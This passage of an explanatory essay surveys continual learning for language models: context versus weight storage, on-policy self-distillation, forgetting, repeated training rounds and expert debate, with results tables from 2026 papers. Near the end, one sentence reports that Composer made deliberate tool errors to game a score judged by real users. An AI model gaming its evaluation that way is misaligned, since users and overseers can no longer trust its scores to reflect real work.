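| When a lesson takes effect | At once | When the model next reads the note | After more training |
| Main cost | Memory that grows with every token | Finding the right note | Computing, and the risk of forgetting other things |
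| After the session | Lost unless someone saves it | Kept | Kept |
| Can a person check it? | Yes, by reading the record | Yes | Hardly |

Notes were enough for the newest models to improve at Earthborne Rangers, and a company can give the same notes to a different model. But *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the right note becomes harder to find as notes accumulate, and that a note from a different situation can mislead the model.

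Patel compares storage in the context and in the weights, using Llama 3 70B. For every token in its context, this model keeps two lists of 1,024 numbers in each of its 80 layers. At two bytes per number, that comes to

80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or 320 kilobytes. The model also has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights provide

(70 × 10⁹ × 16) / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.075 bits

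per training token. Since 320 kilobytes is about 2.6 million bits, the model uses 35 million times as much storage for a token in its context as for a token in its training.

This is why keeping years of experience in the context would take so much memory. After about 430,000 tokens, Llama's working memory would take up more space than its weights. The ratio also fits Patel's view that compression helps a learner to generalise. The weights have so little room per token of training text that they can't store most of it and have to capture recurring patterns instead.

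But the ratio measures storage, and a model doesn't learn 35 million times as much from a token in its context. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify one. The rest of the 2.6 million bits are intermediate results that the model could recompute from the text. Some newer models also need much less memory per token.

The figure for the weights is tiny partly because Meta trained the model on so many tokens. If a company trained the same weights on a million tokens from one job, the same calculation would give over a million bits per token, and the ratio would fall to about two. The weights have plenty of room for one job, but it is hard to add a new lesson without damaging what they already store.

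### On-policy self-distillation

Patel thinks on-policy self-distillation, which uses two copies of one model, might produce such a change. Suppose an agent has spent a week with a company's database and discovered that electronics prices are in cents. The company saves a record or summary of the session. One copy of the model, the student, is given a task without the record and writes an answer one token at a time. The other copy, the teacher, has the record in its context. At each point in the student's answer, the teacher calculates its own probability for each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The method is "on-policy" because the student is trained on text it wrote itself.

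If the student gives token *v* a probability of *s*(*v*) and the teacher gives it *q*(*v*), a standard measure of their disagreement is

*D* = Σ *s*(*v*) ln[*s*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)],

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the student has just written the name of the price column. The teacher gives a 90 per cent chance to dividing by 100 next, while the student gives it 10 per cent. Treating everything else as a single alternative, *D* = 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) = 1.76. If training raises the student's figure to 80 per cent, *D* falls to 0.04. Where the record makes no difference, the two copies already agree and there is little to change.

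The student gets a correction at every token without anyone having to supply a score, whereas ordinary RL gives one score for a whole attempt. But if the agent drew the wrong lesson from its week, the student will learn that too.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with example answers rather than an agent's own experience. In one experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model had to learn about natural disasters that happened after its original training.

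| How the model learned | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Training on example answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Right article in the context, weights unchanged | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation thus put nearly as much into the weights as the model could use from its context. But the teacher had seen a correct answer as well as the article, and on a job there is often no correct answer to show it. When the teacher saw only the article, the student got 75 per cent of the direct questions right.

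The team also used self-distillation to teach one model three skills in turn, and the model kept the earlier skills as it learned later ones. With ordinary training on example answers, performance on each skill dropped once training moved on to the next. But self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary training, and it did worse with a three-billion-parameter model, because such a small model learns too little from its context to be a good teacher.

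### What models retained from their own experience

In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) used an agent's own trial and error to update its model's weights. The agent attempted 749 programming tasks and six text-adventure games several times each, with its earlier attempts in its context. After training the model on this experience, the researchers removed the earlier attempts from the context and tested it on the same tasks.

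| | Programming tasks solved | Average game score |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Experience in the context | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Ordinary training on the record | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Distillation into the weights | 51.4% | 43.8 |

The model kept 65 per cent of the gain from experience in programming ((51.4 − 5.3)/(76.4 − 5.3)) and 93 per cent in the games. Training the model to reproduce the record brought almost no improvement, which supports Patel's remark that people don't get better at a job by memorising a transcript of every day.

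The model had already worked on these tasks, so it may have remembered solutions as well as methods. On 494 new programming tasks, its success rate rose from 4.6 to 8.8 per cent. Some of what it learned was general enough to transfer, but the gain was far smaller than on the tasks it had already seen.

Patel wrote that learning in the weights means giving up the sample efficiency of learning in context. These results suggest that a model can keep much of that efficiency. Conventional RL solved only 17.7 per cent of the programming tasks, although it used almost ten times as many attempts. Distillation used extra computing to make up for scarce experience. As the teacher wrote more training text about the same experience, the share the model retained rose from 32 to 65 per cent.

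However, Gou and colleagues departed from the on-policy method. Their teacher went through the recorded attempts and wrote what it would now do at each step, and the student learned to copy those decisions. The student kept 96.7 per cent of the gain on one game and 98.4 per cent on another. When the student wrote the text instead, it kept 9.1 and 0.4 per cent.

To find out why, Hao and colleagues sorted mathematics problems by how often the student solved them before training. On problems it had solved more than 60 per cent of the time, on-policy training worked better than copying the teacher. On problems it had failed in all 128 attempts, on-policy training barely helped, while copying the teacher helped a lot, because in on-policy training the teacher can't correct an approach that the student never tries. They also taught models invented facts. With on-policy training, longer answers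 took longer to learn, because the student had to start producing the first part before the teacher could usefully correct the rest.

On-policy self-distillation therefore has a weakness much like that of RL, which learns nothing when every attempt fails. This weakness is serious on a new job, where an employee most needs to learn what they never do correctly. Hao and colleagues got better results by having the model find the faulty passage in the student's work and the teacher rewrite only that passage.

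### Forgetting, and what happens after several rounds

*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet et al., 2026) measured forgetting in 1,200 training runs with two small models. Two of the five tasks contradicted what the models already knew. In one, all numbers were in base nine, but the models weren't told. A workplace with its own unusual convention poses the same kind of problem.

Ordinary training on example answers usually taught the new task best, but where it did, scores on tests of general ability fell by 3 to 21 points. Most versions of self-distillation caused less forgetting for the same amount of learning. On the contradictory tasks, models typically learned about eight points more when the teacher wrote the text, with almost no difference in forgetting. The similar forgetting is surprising because Shenfeld and colleagues had credited the student's own writing with preventing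 it.

Results also depended on whether the teacher's weights stayed fixed or slowly followed the student's. On base-nine arithmetic, choosing the right speed raised one model's score by 42 points and lowered its general ability by only 0.6 points. But when the teacher followed too quickly, that model ended up no better on any task than before training, and sometimes worse. A company that retrained a model for each customer would have to find good settings for jobs it knew little about.

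A model that learns on the job also has to do so repeatedly. In *ReSAIL*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) put agents through three rounds of gathering experience and training on it. One method they tested, from *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), extracts lessons from an agent's work and distils them into the weights without further access to the user's systems. These are the success rates of an eight-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar household chores in ALFWorld, where it scored 57.0 per cent before any training.

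| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Experiential Learning | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |
| The same with ReSAIL | 70.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Gou and colleagues' method | 62.0% | 56.0% | 46.6% |

Without ReSAIL, the agent improved at first and then became worse than if it had never learned anything. After each round, the student becomes the next teacher, and Jin and colleagues found that the new teacher was less successful than before, even with the same helpful information in its context. ReSAIL trains the model mainly on the steps where experience changes the teacher's predictions most, and also trains it to remain able to use such information.

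Gou and colleagues got better results with their own method, which raised the average score on six games from 7.1 to 47.0 over five rounds. This may be because they used the same six games in every round, so the model could relearn anything it had lost. Real jobs fall somewhere in between, since some tasks come up every week and others once a year.

### Dreaming

Patel also proposes "dreaming", in which a model would use a lot of computing power to build a simulation of the work it has seen, then practise there and update its weights. His precedent is EfficientZero, a game-playing program. He says that after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a person given the same time. It played dozens of simulated games for each step in the real game. Patel calls dreaming much more speculative than self-distillation, because an office or a market is far harder to simulate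 than a game.

Gou and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale. They had a model predict how a text-adventure game would respond, so that the teacher could keep playing without the real game. Across five games, the student kept 57 per cent of the gain from experience when the teacher's practice included one imagined response, and 84 per cent when it included none. On *Detective*, it kept only 19 per cent after long imagined playthroughs, in which errors could build up. But on *Acorncourt*, one imagined response raised the student's score to 53.6, above the 38.5 the model had reached with its experience in the context, so practice in an imagined game can sometimes take a model beyond what it had already worked out.

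But an agent that understands a database could practice queries all night and still not know that someone will add a new price column in the morning.

### Whether the weights have to change

Sutton and Javed's main argument is what they call the big world hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's interview, they say that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents, so every agent relies on rough approximations and has to keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. When the interviewer mentioned that self-driving car companies train in simulators, Javed asked how many engineers had built the simulators and how often they had to correct them after real-world tests. He would rather have agents build and correct their own simulators, which is close to Patel's idea of dreaming.

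They also have a plan to prevent forgetting. In ordinary training, each weight *wᵢ* changes by a step in the direction that reduces the error,

*wᵢ* ← *wᵢ* − *αᵢgᵢ*,

where *gᵢ* is the slope of the error and *αᵢ* is the step size. Sutton wants the network to learn a separate *αᵢ* for every weight. Most would be tiny, so a new example would hardly disturb old knowledge. The network would also keep receiving new units with random weights, as material for new ideas. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", but Javed says that a language model would have to train this way from the beginning, and they expect the work to take a couple of years.

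The hypothesis is a good reason to think that no amount of training before release will be enough, but a weaker reason to think that the weights must change, because a model that learns in its context is also adjusting to its surroundings. Javed accepts that some learning can stay in the context. As an example of learning that can't, he cites people who lose their sense of where their limbs are and take two or three years to learn to walk by watching their feet, but this is a bodily skill, like playing the saxophone.

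Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, expects better context and memory features to be enough. He says models already pick up subtle context very quickly, and he quotes ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet. When Patel distinguished adapting to a new task from learning on the fly, Chollet said they sounded like the same thing. They are the same in a puzzle game that lasts a few minutes, but over months an agent also has to retain what it learned. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agrees with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle.

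Ryan Greenblatt doesn't think a new kind of learning is necessary. He argued in 2025 that ordinary fine-tuning with a little RL would probably have solved Patel's problem with podcast transcripts, and that companies didn't offer this as a convenient feature. He conceded that models are still poor judges of their own work. Composer's deliberate tool errors show that a model can game a score even when real users do the judging.

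Greenblatt also doubts that AI has to match human sample efficiency before it transforms the economy. He estimates that a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10²³ calculations, while the largest training runs will soon use 10²⁷, or more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. A company that could train models as efficiently as people learn would therefore have a model far beyond human ability almost at once. He expects AI to automate AI research before it becomes that efficient, by using more computing power and simulated practice to compensate. When asked for evidence that RL was becoming more sample-efficient, he acknowledged that little was publicly available.

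Nesov separates two problems that people often treat as one. The first is memory, which would be solved if a model had a practically endless context and its performance hardly declined as the context filled up. He thought this would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. The second is becoming good at an obscure job. A model could remember every conversation with a client without developing the skill the client needs, and Nesov thinks developing it will take RL aimed at the particular situations that one copy of a model faces.

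Self-distillation mainly helps with memory. The teacher is the same model with a record in its context, so one round mostly passes on what the model had already worked out. If an agent never understood why a client kept rejecting its drafts, it won't learn why from distilling the session. Repeated rounds could go further, because a better agent gathers better experience, as happened in Gou and colleagues' games. But the experiments so far have lasted only three to five rounds, on tasks that a program can score, while the weekly updates Patel imagines would amount to about fifty rounds a year.
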